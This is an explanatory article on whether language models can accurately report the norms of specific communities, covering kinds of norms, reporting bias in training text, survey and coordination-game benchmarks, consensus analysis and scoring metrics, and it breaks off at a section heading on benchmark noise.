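# Can language models reliably report the norms of a specific community?

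## What a community's norm is, and how a language model comes to report one

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and writes answers to what users type. People ask these models about facts and about customs, such as how much notice a tenant usually gives, whether a nurse may accept a gift from a patient, or how a religious community receives a guest. A community's norms are the practices its members commonly follow and the standards they use to judge one another. The community may be a country, a trade, a profession, a minority or an online forum.

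Some users act on a model's answers at once. An AI assistant that sends emails or makes purchases for somebody has to anticipate how other people will react, and the rules it would need are largely unwritten, as Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) point out in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. Market researchers put survey questions to models instead of customers. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026), a sceptical essay written for a graduate seminar on forecasting, mentions several startups and hundreds of research papers pursuing the idea. Lawyers and courts need to know about custom when a contract leaves something out, because a usage of trade may fill the gap. A usage of trade is a practice so regular in a place or trade that the parties to a deal may expect it to be followed. All of these users can get a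 quick and cheap account of the custom from a model.

### One question, four answers

Take a question from the book trade. May a bookshop send unsold copies back to the publisher for credit? That sounds like a request for a single fact, but it can ask for any of these:

- What do booksellers and publishers actually do?
- What do they approve or disapprove of?
- What does each of them privately think?
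- What does the written rule provide?

In practice, booksellers routinely return books, at least in the United States. Macmillan's *Selling Books*, a textbook passage, puts returns at about 20 percent of the books that independent shops order and up to 40 percent for mass merchandisers such as Walmart.

Approval is harder to establish, and it probably differs between publishers and shops. Publishers bear the cost of returns, and according to Macmillan they have talked for years about ending them. Shops seem to approve of them. Parker Brothers, the maker of Monopoly, failed to break into children's publishing in the early 1980s, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Returns Policies* attributes this partly to the company's refusal to take books back. That explanation is equally consistent with shops thinking a publisher owes them the right to return stock and with shops declining a bad deal.

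People who do the same thing can feel differently about it. In Publishers Weekly's *Booksellers on Returns* (2003), Jay Weaver of University Bookstore, which generally gave books nine to 12 months to sell, admitted that "it bothers me to return something you thought would be really big". Barry Rossnick, a buyer for the eight Books Inc. stores, had no qualms about clearing out books that did not sell.

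The British book trade also has a written rule on returns, published by BIC, its supply-chain organisation. For backlist (older) titles, BIC's *New Collateral Role of Sales and Returns History* (2022) permits returns within 15 calendar months of the most recent invoice, provided the title has sold during the current 15-month window. BIC's *Role of Sales and Returns History* (2025) counts the month of the request as month one, so the window for a request made in January 2024 starts in November 2022. An individual contract may set different terms. The International Publishers Association's *Are book returns essential to the book business* describes firm sale, with no option to return, as well as contracts that allow returns for an agreed period and consignment deals under which the shop pays only for what it has sold.

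Suppose an American shop owner wants to know how long colleagues usually wait, and a model answers "yes, within 15 months". The owner would get another country's rule instead of a description of what colleagues usually do, and could not tell this from the answer.

### What makes something a norm

The standard names for two of these senses come from social psychology. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) use "descriptive norm" for what most people do and "injunctive norm" for what most people approve or disapprove of. They warn that the two are easy to confuse because a group often does what it approves of.

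To separate them, Cialdini and colleagues studied littering, which most people disapprove of. They put a handbill under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital garage and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. Every two hours, the experimenters switched the garage between clean and littered. In the clean garage 11 percent of drivers dropped the handbill, against 41 percent in the littered one. The gap was widest (6 percent against 54) when a confederate had just dropped a handbill in front of the driver, which drew attention to the floor. Society's disapproval of littering was the same in every condition. Drivers littered more when the floor showed that others had, so the injunctive norm alone would have been a poor predictor of their behaviour.

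The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a stricter account in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*. Her account covers situations in which people's interests partly conflict but all could gain by cooperating. A rule for such a situation is a social norm in a population if enough members meet two conditions. They know that the rule exists and applies to that type of situation, and they prefer to follow it if they believe both that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people must also believe that others might sanction them for breaking the rule, even if only through gossip.

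The preference is conditional, which separates a norm from a habit. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whatever her neighbours do, but she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. The definition also ties a norm to a population, so the same rule can be a norm in one group and not in another. And it allows a norm to exist where nobody can be seen obeying it. Bicchieri cites an anthropologist's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and so create a debt. An observer who counted repaid favours would have missed the norm of repaying them, because it was strong enough to make people avoid receiving favours at all.

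In a single place, a practice can be acceptable in some of these four senses and not in others. Bicchieri imagines a country where many people personally condemn corruption and the law forbids bribing officials, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. Nobody can answer "Is bribery acceptable there?" without knowing which sense is meant.

Personal attitude causes the subtlest trouble because it is easily mistaken for the injunctive norm. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes what a person believes people ought to do from what that person thinks others believe, and notes that often only the second belief affects behaviour. Its example is a study of landlords, which Bicchieri places in Oregon in the early 1970s. Every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Psychologists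 call it pluralistic ignorance when people wrongly suppose that their own view is unusual. Counting the landlords' own opinions would therefore show much more acceptance of unmarried couples than asking them what other landlords accept.

### How a model arrives at its answer

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a text. It assigns a probability to each possible next word, and its internal numbers are then adjusted to make the actual next word more probable. This is repeated across an enormous quantity of writing. No step checks whether a sentence is true of any community, so whatever the model can report about bookselling is a by-product of how people have written about it. The procedure also favours likelier continuations. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants* that this makes groups appear too uniform,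 because the most common view displaces the variety of views among their members.

Developers then train the model further to behave as an assistant. They show it instructions with good responses, train it on human judgements about which of two responses is better, and often add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. This changes how the model expresses what it learned earlier. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured the change in OLMo-2, a model family whose developers released every intermediate stage. They asked for one option at a time, in stated proportions such as 70 percent A and 30 percent B, and compared 200 replies with the target. Their measure was total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the two sets of proportions. A perfect match scores 0,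 and a model that always says A when the target is 70/30 scores 0.3. The average distance rose from 0.24 after the initial training to 0.32 after training on example responses, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. In another model family, further training on text other than instructions did not have this effect. The models were small and the tasks artificial, but the trend is a problem for anyone asking about a divided community, because a model trained this way tends to repeat one answer where members would give several.

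A language model can also shift its report of what people do towards what they should do. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Value Biases*, asked GPT-4 for the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind for everyday quantities such as hours of television. In 24 of 36 cases, the quick answer was on the ideal side of the average. This is weak evidence, because the quick answers were around three for very different quantities, including 3.7 calories a day. Their experiment with an invented hobby, "glubbing", gives better evidence. They gave GPT-4 a hundred people's weekly glubbing hours, with grades and a note on whether glubbing was healthy. When they asked for the average, GPT-4 got it about right, but when they asked for the first number that came to mind, the answer shifted towards the healthy end. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the result is still a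 reason to ask for the average explicitly when that is what you want.

The last influence on the answer is the prompt, which is everything the model receives along with the question, including documents that the user pastes in or a search tool fetches. Users can name the community there and say which sense of "norm" they mean. If they name no community, the answer can still reflect one more than others. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of four models gave ratings closest to those they gave for the United States.

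### Why text is an uneven record of practice

People seldom write down what everybody already knows. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), showed how much this skews the record by counting terms in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times, and "was late" outnumbered "was on time" by about fifteen to one. They explain the pattern partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which says that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, and partly by people's preference for writing about interesting things. Norms are subject to the same bias. Booksellers who all follow a custom, for example, have little reason to describe it to one another and are more likely to write about someone breaking it.

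Text does carry indirect traces of what is ordinary. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep daily, and Gordon and Van Durme proposed mining such sentences. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that early language models picked up some of what people leave unsaid but overestimated very rare events. The best recent evidence on whether more text would fix the rest comes from models that link images with text, which struggle with counting and spatial relations because captions rarely mention either. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) found that more data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not fix this weakness, but asking annotators specifically for the missing information helped. This is only an analogy, since counting objects in a photograph is very different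 from knowing a trade's customs, but both problems arise because people leave out the same things, however many of them write.

A model's report of a community's norms also depends on who wrote its training text. Wang and colleagues observe that this text rarely records an author's identity. When a passage names a group explicitly, an outsider may well have written it, so a model asked to speak as a member can reproduce the outsider's picture of the group. In an example the paper quotes, GPT-4 answers a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision and dwells on being unable to see images of crowds at the border, which is a sighted person's guess at how blindness affects someone's politics.

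Official rules are much better documented than habits. BIC's 15-month rule is published in dated versions with a worked example, whereas the evidence that one American shop allowed its books nine to 12 months is a buyer's remark to a trade magazine in 2003. Prohibitions can leave even less evidence, since people mostly don't do what is forbidden. Bicchieri's examples are the rules against staring at passers-by and touching people one does not know well, which newcomers to a country learn by breaking them.

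If a model depends on written discussion, its answers should be better for norms that people argue about openly. Eriksson and colleagues found a similar pattern: models tracked differences between societies better for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper. They suggest this is because people discuss vulgarity more explicitly in text, but call the explanation provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

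### Two ways of asking

The simpler method is the direct estimate, in which the user names a community and asks what its members do or approve of, and the model answers without playing a member. Eriksson and colleagues asked each model to estimate the average rating that people in a named society would give a situation, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5, and averaged five replies. Jang and colleagues asked the model, in a single request, for the percentage of the population that would choose each survey answer. Percentages suit a community whose members disagree, because an average can hide an even split.

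Silicon sampling has the model answer as many simulated people and pools the results. Jang and colleagues tested a version with 100 profiles, each specifying race, sex, age, education, income and party. The model answered each question once per profile, and the 100 answers stood in for a poll. The method assumes that each reply behaves like a draw from the range of answers that real people with that profile would give. Jang and colleagues dispute this because they found that the model often gives the same answer every time it is given the same profile. Recht makes the more basic objection that correctly predicting a survey's result does not establish that a simulation has measured what a public thinks.

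The choice of method also affects which sense of "norm" the researcher measures. Simulated people who answer for themselves supply personal attitudes. A flawless simulation of those Oregon landlords would show that they all accept unmarried couples, but not what they believed about each other. To learn that, the researcher has to ask each simulated landlord about the others. A direct estimate can address any of the senses, but only if the question specifies which one.

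### What "reliable" has to mean

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) distinguishes tests of whether a model's answers reflect what they ought to from tests of whether they match what people report. Testing whether a model reliably reports norms requires the second kind. A model that correctly reports an unjust custom therefore passes, regardless of whether anyone should follow that custom.

A model's answers have to be accurate for the community in question, which a good average across many communities does not guarantee. They also have to be more accurate than the majority's norms would be. Suppose a small trade shares nine out of ten customs with commerce at large. A model that has no information about the trade and reports general commercial practice gets nine right, but the one it misses is quite likely the reason somebody asked. Reporting the norm of a larger or better-documented population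 in this way is majority substitution, and its accuracy is the majority baseline. Only accuracy above that baseline is evidence of local knowledge.

A model should give the same answer when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. For example, it should give the same answer to "Do shops usually return unsold books?" and "Is it common for shops to return unsold books?" Its answer to "Do publishers mind?" may differ, because that question has a different meaning.

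Finally, someone must be able to check the answer. Jang and colleagues concede that nobody can verify a model's description of a new population in advance if there is no survey data, which is often the case for small communities. A bookseller who is told "15 months, under BIC's rule" can look up the rule, but to check "most shops wait about a year" they would need to know which shops were counted, in what year, and by whom.

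## Establishing what the community actually does and approves

To check a model's claim that most shops wait about a year before returning unsold books, researchers first need evidence of how long shops actually wait. That evidence is the benchmark, and different questions require different kinds of evidence.

Records of behaviour, such as the dates on invoices and returns slips, show what shops do but not whether publishers resent it. They also miss norms that people satisfy by avoiding the situations where those norms apply, as the Ik did when they mended their roofs at night. An attitude survey collects booksellers' own opinions of returns, while a norm survey collects their judgments of what is appropriate in the trade or what colleagues would approve of. An expert informant, such as a buyer with thirty years in the business, can cover all of this in an afternoon and explain the exceptions,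 but may describe the trade as it was when they learned it. In commerce, signed contracts are another record, and a tester can hide a clause and ask the model to supply it.

Researchers who write the answer key themselves may record answers that other people would reject. *Empirically evaluating commonsense intelligence in large language models with large-scale human judgments* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) describes an audit of ten common-sense benchmarks. Independent annotators relabelled the items and contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers on some benchmarks.

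### A survey of ninety societies

The largest benchmark for everyday conduct is the Global Study of Everyday Norms. Between July 2023 and May 2024, an international network of researchers asked 25,422 people in 90 societies how appropriate different behaviours are in different situations. The network described the design in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, published in 2025. The researchers combined each of 15 behaviours (arguing, bargaining, crying, cursing, eating, flirting, kissing, laughing, listening to headphones, reading a newspaper, resting, shouting in anger, singing, talking and using a mobile phone) with each of ten situations (a bus, a funeral, a job interview, a library, a cinema, a party, a public park, a restaurant, a city pavement and a workplace).

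Each participant rated a random selection of the 150 combinations, to limit fatigue, on a six-step scale from "extremely inappropriate" (−2.5) to "extremely appropriate" (+2.5). The benchmark for singing on a bus in Peru, for example, is the average of the Peruvian ratings for that combination. The number of ratings per average ranges from 1 to 217, with a median of 54. A few averages are missing, partly because the Saudi questionnaire left out kissing and the Kuwaiti one left out kissing and flirting.

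An average of 54 ratings is not very precise. With an assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points among individual ratings within a society, the average has a standard error of about 0.2, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.3. A gap of a few tenths of a point between two countries on one item could therefore easily be chance. Patterns across many items or countries are more reliable.

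The samples are not representative. Local researchers recruited whoever they could by email, through social media or through survey firms. The average participant was 27, and about 70 percent of those who gave their status were students. Eriksson and colleagues, who used the survey to test four models and found that the models understated differences between societies, report two checks on the samples. First, they compared national averages from the survey's questions about values with averages from nationally representative samples that other researchers had asked similar questions. The two sets of averages correlated at 0.73 for freedom of choice (attitudes to divorce, abortion and homosexuality), 0.74 for gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God. Second, in 54 societies with enough students, averages from students alone correlated at 0.98 with averages from all participants.

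The second check is weaker than it looks, because students make up most of "everybody". The first is better evidence that the survey puts societies in roughly the right order, but it tests values, not norms. A correlation also would not show whether young volunteers everywhere were more permissive than their compatriots by the same amount.

The survey asked participants for their own judgement of what is appropriate, not what others in their society would say. The two probably agree for singing on a bus, but they may differ where people keep their opinions to themselves. The survey is no better as a source on descriptive norms, because the researchers had far fewer ratings of how common each act was and pooled them across the world.

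A benchmark also describes norms at one point in time, and norms change. Twelve of the behaviours come from a survey by other researchers between 2000 and 2003, so the results can be compared over time in 26 societies. In the 22 societies that the main analysis covered, crying had become more acceptable in all of them, by 0.56 points on average, while flirting had become less acceptable in most. A model that has learned from decades of text could therefore report the norm of twenty years ago instead of the current one.

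### Paying people to predict one another

Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, devised a way to measure what people jointly regard as appropriate, separately from what each of them thinks. They asked 199 people in Pittsburgh and Michigan to read about someone dividing money with a stranger and rate every possible division on a four-point scale, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They then picked one division at random and paid $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session.

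The payment rewards participants for predicting other people's answers rather than giving their own opinion. Suppose a participant sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money. If she expects most of the room to tick "very inappropriate", her best chance of the bonus is to tick it too. In this coordination game, any answer earns the bonus if most people choose it, so participants need some common knowledge to converge on, and Krupka and Weber argue that a shared norm provides it. They left out a neutral midpoint because people might have converged on it simply for being in the middle.

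The method detects fine distinctions. In one version of the story, the decision maker starts with $10 and the stranger with nothing. In the other, they start with $5 each, and the decision maker may give or take money. Both versions can end with $8 for the decision maker and $2 for the stranger, if the decision maker gives $2 in the first or takes $3 in the second. On a scale from −1 to +1, participants rated the giving at −0.44 and the taking at −0.67. Krupka and Weber then used such ratings to predict how a separate group would play the games for real money, and the ratings accounted for a good deal of the variation in behaviour.

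Averages can also mislead here. For giving away the whole $10, 43 percent chose "very appropriate", 26 percent chose "very inappropriate", and only 18 percent chose "somewhat appropriate". The average was 0.18, which looks like mild approval. A model that reported mild approval would match the average but misdescribe the group, so a benchmark should keep the whole distribution.

The group that participants are asked to match matters a great deal. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) asked students born inside and outside the United States about tipping and punctuality, and had them match either a random student at their university or one defined by place of birth. A tester could do the same for a trade or a minority, given participants who know the group. Those participants may not need to be directly involved in the conduct. In *Identifying social norms using coordination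 games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015) studied a single laboratory game about dividing money, and got much the same norms from people who divided it, people who received it and onlookers. In a real firm, by contrast, Krupka and Weber note that other researchers used the method to show that financial advisers and their supervisors differed over how to treat clients, which a single benchmark for the firm would have hidden.

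### When there is no answer key

In a small community, a tester may be able to reach only a few people, who may disagree, and will not know whom to believe. Anthropologists often face this problem. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) shows how to estimate what each informant knows using only the pattern of agreement among their answers.

Take yes-or-no questions. Informant *i* knows the answer with probability *d_i*, which Romney and colleagues call competence, and otherwise guesses. Two informants both know the answer with probability *d_i d_j*, and then they agree. In every other case at least one of them is guessing, so they agree half the time. The expected match rate is

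*d_i d_j* + (1 − *d_i d_j*)/2 = (1 + *d_i d_j*)/2

The product of two people's competences is therefore one less than twice their match rate. A single pair gives only one equation for two unknown competences, so solving for them takes at least three people, whose three pairs give three equations with three unknowns.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each answer 100 questions about bookselling. Ann and Ben agree on 86, Ann and Cara on 77, and Ben and Cara on 74. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the two products that involve Ann and dividing by the third gives the square of her competence: 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81. Ann's competence is therefore 0.9, so Ben's is 0.72/0.9 = 0.8 and Cara's is 0.54/0.9 = 0.6.

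These figures also show how much weight to give each person's answer. Including lucky guesses, Ann is right 95 percent of the time, Ben 90 percent and Cara 80 percent. Suppose Ann answers "no" to a question and the other two answer "yes". The probability of getting those three answers is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.036 if the truth is "yes" and 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.019 if it is "no". If the two were equally likely beforehand, "yes" now has a 65 percent chance of being correct. If Cara's competence had been only 0.2, Ann's answer would have outweighed the other two.

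Romney and colleagues tried this with 41 students on a 40-question general knowledge test. Their estimates of each student's competence, based on agreement between students, correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, and the method identified 39 of the 40 correct answers. With only four students, it still identified 37. By their calculations, nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 would be enough to answer at least 95 percent of yes-or-no questions with 99 percent confidence.

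That efficiency depends on strong assumptions. Each question must have one correct answer for the whole group, and informants must answer independently of one another. Each informant must also be equally competent on every question, though the method tolerates some departure from this. Romney and colleagues check the fit by testing whether a single underlying factor, competence, explains most of the agreement.

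The check can reveal that a community has no common answer. In a Guatemalan town, 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, and they agreed so well that their average competence was 0.82. Their answers about which diseases need hot or cold remedies did not fit the model, even for a more promising subgroup. Romney and colleagues concluded that these informants had no coherent shared beliefs on the subject. Someone who asked only one healer would probably have gotten a list of which diseases need hot or cold remedies and mistaken it for the town's custom.

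The method cannot detect a mistake that most informants share. In the students' test, it got only one answer wrong, on a question about the star of the film *Spartacus*, because most of the students thought his surname was Burton.

### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

If three language models took the place of Ann, Ben and Cara and agreed about a trade's customs, their agreement might seem to be evidence that their answers are at least partly right.

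The small trade in the earlier example shares nine out of ten customs with commerce at large. If three models have no information about the trade and always report general commercial practice, they will agree on all 100 questions, and the formula will give each of them a competence of 1. All three will still be wrong about the ten customs peculiar to the trade. Testing for a single factor would not reveal the error, because the models do share one set of answers, which comes from general commerce rather than the trade.

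The formula treats agreement as a sign of knowledge because people who guess independently agree only half the time. Models learn from overlapping text and can easily pick up the same mistakes. Eriksson and colleagues found that four models from three companies did well and badly on the same behaviours, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.90. Those correlations might only mean that some behaviours are harder to judge, but all four models also rated conduct as less acceptable, on average, than the survey's participants did, which independent guessing would not produce. Agreement among five replies from one model is even weaker evidence of knowledge, because all five come from the same training.

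Romney and colleagues offer a test of whether informants answer independently. If they do, then once someone has marked each answer right or wrong, the informants' marks should be almost uncorrelated. To apply the test to models, a tester needs verified answers from the community to at least some of the questions. Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, because if two models give incompatible answers to a clear question, at least one of them is wrong.

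### Communities that are wrong about themselves

Members of a community can be mistaken about one another, so even perfect access to them does not settle every question about its norms. The best-documented case is in Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), *Misperceived Social Norms*. They brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 from the same part of the city. The men answered anonymously on their phones whether "women should be allowed to work outside the home", then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess.

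Of these men, 87 percent agreed with the statement. On average they guessed that 63 percent did, and 72 percent of them guessed too low, although the typical participant knew half the people in the room. In a national online survey of about 1,500 married men of the same ages, 82 percent agreed and 92 percent underestimated how many agreed.

Bursztyn and colleagues used a list experiment to test whether the men were just telling researchers what they wanted to hear. Some respondents counted how many statements on a list they agreed with, without saying which. Others did the same with a list that also included the statement about women. The difference between the two average counts gives the share who agree with the added statement, without any individual revealing their view of it. That share was 80 percent. In an older, nationally representative survey, 77 percent of Saudi men were in favour.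 A later survey of male and female students at King Saud University, reported in *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely reproduced the underestimate, but found markedly different patterns for questions about the effect on the family.

The mistaken belief affected what the men did. Bursztyn and colleagues told a random half of the Riyadh participants how the men in their session had answered. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the informed men, 32 percent signed their wives up, compared with 23 percent of the rest. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men said that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the others. The difference in the wives' employment was too small to distinguish from chance.

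Many men in a further survey said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and those men had by far the largest misperceptions. If people keep quiet about an opinion because they think it's unpopular, their writing will probably also understate how common it is, which could mislead anything that learns from text.

### Which answer the model should give

Each of the methods above would give a different result in Riyadh. A record of behaviour would show that about 8 percent of the men's wives worked outside the home before the experiment. An attitude survey would show that 87 percent of the men supported women working outside the home. Krupka and Weber's method might well show disapproval, because it pays people to predict others' answers and these men predicted badly. This would not be a fault in the method, because in Bicchieri's account a norm depends on what people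 believe others expect. So men who mostly don't object to women working can still have a norm against it.

The right answer therefore depends on what the user wants to know. If the user asks whether men there approve, the model should give the 87 percent figure and note that it comes from young married men with some college education. If the user wants to predict how those men will behave in front of their neighbours, the model should also give the 63 percent figure. If the user just asks "Is it acceptable?", the model should give both figures and explain the difference.

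Whichever figure a model gives may change people's behaviour. Bursztyn and colleagues worked with a Saudi survey company that offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and a better-paid version of the job in shopping malls. Telling the women beforehand about the 82 percent support in the national survey raised the share who chose the malls from 18 to 33 percent. A model that presented men's beliefs about other men's views to such women as men's own views would help keep the mistake going.

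*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) partly tests whether models can distinguish what people are willing to do from what others believe they are willing to do. It uses a survey of 125 countries, in which 69 percent of people worldwide said they would give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming, but people believed that only 43 percent would. The researchers asked four models, all small or by now dated, to estimate what people in each country believed about others. Given only the country's name, Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by 7.6 percentage points on average and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 13. When the prompt also gave the true level of willingness, Claude's error fell to 5.4 points, but GPT-4o mini's rose from 9 to 14 because its estimates moved too close to the true figure. Errors were larger in poorer and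 less connected countries.

So some models can describe a misperception when explicitly asked to. When the prompt gave the country's full statistics, including its true level of willingness, Claude did about as well as a simple regression on the same data, so this is not strong evidence of local knowledge. Powdthavee and Geiger also did not test for the more worrying error, in which a model asked how many people are actually willing gives the lower figure that people believe.

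The test would not be hard to run. Nguyen and colleagues asked people and models whether they agreed with thousands of everyday statements and whether they thought most other people would. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) borrows a design from a 1993 study that asked students how comfortable they, their friends and the average student were with campus drinking. That study varied the order of the questions so that order could not create the gap between the answers. A tester could ask a model, in separate conversations, how many young married men in Riyadh support women working and how many those men think do. An answer near 63 percent to the first question would suggest that the model was repeating the men's misperception. An answer near 87 percent would be harder to interpret, since the study may have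 been in the model's training data.

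## Scoring a model's report so that majority norms do not pass as local knowledge

The obvious ways of comparing a model's answers with a benchmark give high marks to a model that knows only the majority's norms. In an invented example, three communities rate four things people do on a bus, on the same scale from −2.5 to +2.5 as the survey of 90 societies. A is the majority, and B and C are smaller communities.

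| | Talking | Eating | Singing | Shouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority A | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Community B | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Community C | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |

Four models estimate these ratings, and all of them get A's ratings right. The copying model gives A's ratings for B and C too. The halfway model starts from A's ratings and moves halfway to the true ones, so for B it gives 2, 0.5, −1 and −1.5. The exaggerating model also starts from A's ratings but moves 1.5 times the distance to the true ones. The swapping model gives C's ratings for B and B's for C.

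| Model | Correlation within B | Correlation within C | Mean error for B and C | Compression ratio | Cross-community correlation | Skill over the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Halfway | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exaggerating | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Swapping | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |

The copying model has no information about B or C, yet its report correlates with their norms at 0.90 and 0.95 and is off by only half a point on average.

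### Scores within one community

Write *h(c,b)* for community *c*'s average rating of behaviour *b*, *m(c,b)* for the model's estimate of it, and *n* for the number of behaviours. The mean absolute error for a community is the average size of the model's misses:

*E(c)* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*m(c,b)* − *h(c,b)*|, summed over behaviours

The result is in points on the rating scale, so it is easy to read, but it does not show what a model could have scored without local knowledge. It also does not show the direction of a mistake. The halfway model makes B and C too similar to the majority and the exaggerating model makes them too different, yet both models have the same error.

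Some of the error may come from how the model uses the scale. Eriksson and colleagues therefore report the level offset, which is the average of *m* − *h* with the signs kept, and an adjusted error, which is the error left after subtracting that offset. A model that rates everything 0.4 too low but is otherwise correct has an error of 0.4 and an adjusted error of 0. The adjusted error is fairer for comparing communities, but somebody who asks that model about a borderline case still gets an answer 0.4 too low.

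The correlation across behaviours within a community is

*r(c)* = Σ (*m* − *m̄*)(*h* − *h̄*) / √[Σ (*m* − *m̄*)² × Σ (*h* − *h̄*)²]

where the bars mark averages over the behaviours. It is 1 when the model's estimates rise and fall exactly in line with the community's ratings, whatever their level or spread. In this example it mostly measures whether the model knows that talking on a bus is more acceptable than shouting, which is true in all three communities. Even the swapping model, which is wrong about everything that makes B and C distinctive, scores 0.82.

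### Scores across communities

To find out whether a model can tell communities apart, the tester takes one behaviour at a time and looks across communities. The compression ratio compares the spread of the estimates with the real spread:

*k(b)* = SD of *m(c,b)* across communities / SD of *h(c,b)* across communities

SD is the standard deviation, and the reported figure is the ratio averaged over behaviours. For eating, the three communities' ratings are 1, 0 and 1 and the halfway model's are 1, 0.5 and 1, so its ratio is 0.5. The ratio does not show whether the model assigns the differences to the right communities, so the swapping model scores a perfect 1.

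The cross-community correlation does show that. It has the same formula as *r(c)*, with the sums and averages taken over communities for one behaviour. It ignores the size of the differences, so the halfway and exaggerating models both score 1. It also means little with only three communities. For the copying model it is undefined, because the formula divides by zero when every community gets the same estimate. This happened when Claude Opus 4.6 gave every society the same rating for one of Eriksson and colleagues' 150 combinations. They counted the correlation as zero in one analysis and left it out of another. Zero seems better, since leaving such items out raises the score of a model that shows no local knowledge on them.

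*Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) uses a related structure score for whole distributions of answers. The paper measures the distance between each pair of groups in the survey and in the model's answers, then calculates the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. In its three-group example, one model erases the differences between groups, one exaggerates them and one swaps two groups. All three score about 0.93 out of 1 for accuracy, and only the measures of spread and structure distinguish them. A model that reversed every group's answers would keep the distances between groups unchanged and get a structure score of 1, so the tester has to read that score together with accuracy.

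None of these measures detects a model that makes a community's members too much alike. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, check for this by calculating how much of the variation in answers group membership explains, first among real people and then among simulated ones. Suppose two real groups of equal size differ by 0.5 points on average and the standard deviation inside each is 1.5. Membership explains about 3 percent of the variation. If the simulated groups also differ by 0.5 points, the compression ratio is 1, even if the standard deviation inside each is only 0.1 and membership explains 86 percent of the variation.

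### Comparing whole distributions

For a divided community, the tester compares the percentage of people who gave each answer with the percentages the model reported. Total variation distance is the share of people who would have to change their answers for the two sets of percentages to match. The raters in Krupka and Weber's study were split over how appropriate it was to give away the whole $10. A model that reported 22 percent "somewhat inappropriate" and 78 percent "somewhat appropriate" would match their average rating, but its total variation distance would be 0.69.

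Total variation counts every misplaced answer equally. If everybody in a community answers "somewhat inappropriate", a model scores 1, the worst possible, whether it reports "very inappropriate" or "very appropriate". The earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance, charges more for larger mistakes. For *K* ordered options it is

*D* = (1/(*K* − 1)) × Σ |*H_k* − *M_k*|, summed from *k* = 1 to *K* − 1

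where *H_k* is the share of people who chose option *k* or a lower one, and *M_k* is the model's figure for the same share. The two mistakes now score 0.33 and 0.67. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses this distance for ordered options and total variation for unordered ones, which is a sensible rule.

Some tests collect only one answer from the model. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) count the steps between that answer and the group's most common one. They acknowledge that this overlooks disagreement within the group. For the $10 gift, "very appropriate" would get 0, the best possible score, although a quarter of the raters chose the opposite end of the scale.

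Simulated people can match the real percentages on every question without resembling real people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, built a generator that draws each answer independently from the real percentages, which produces people with combinations of opinions that hardly anyone holds. To detect this, they measure the distance from each real respondent to the nearest simulated one and to the nearest other real one, then divide the 95th percentile of the first distance by that of the second. A second human sample should score about 1, and the generator scored 1.16 on an American values survey. This problem matters more for silicon sampling than for direct estimates, which are not meant to describe individuals.

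### Allowing for noise in the benchmark

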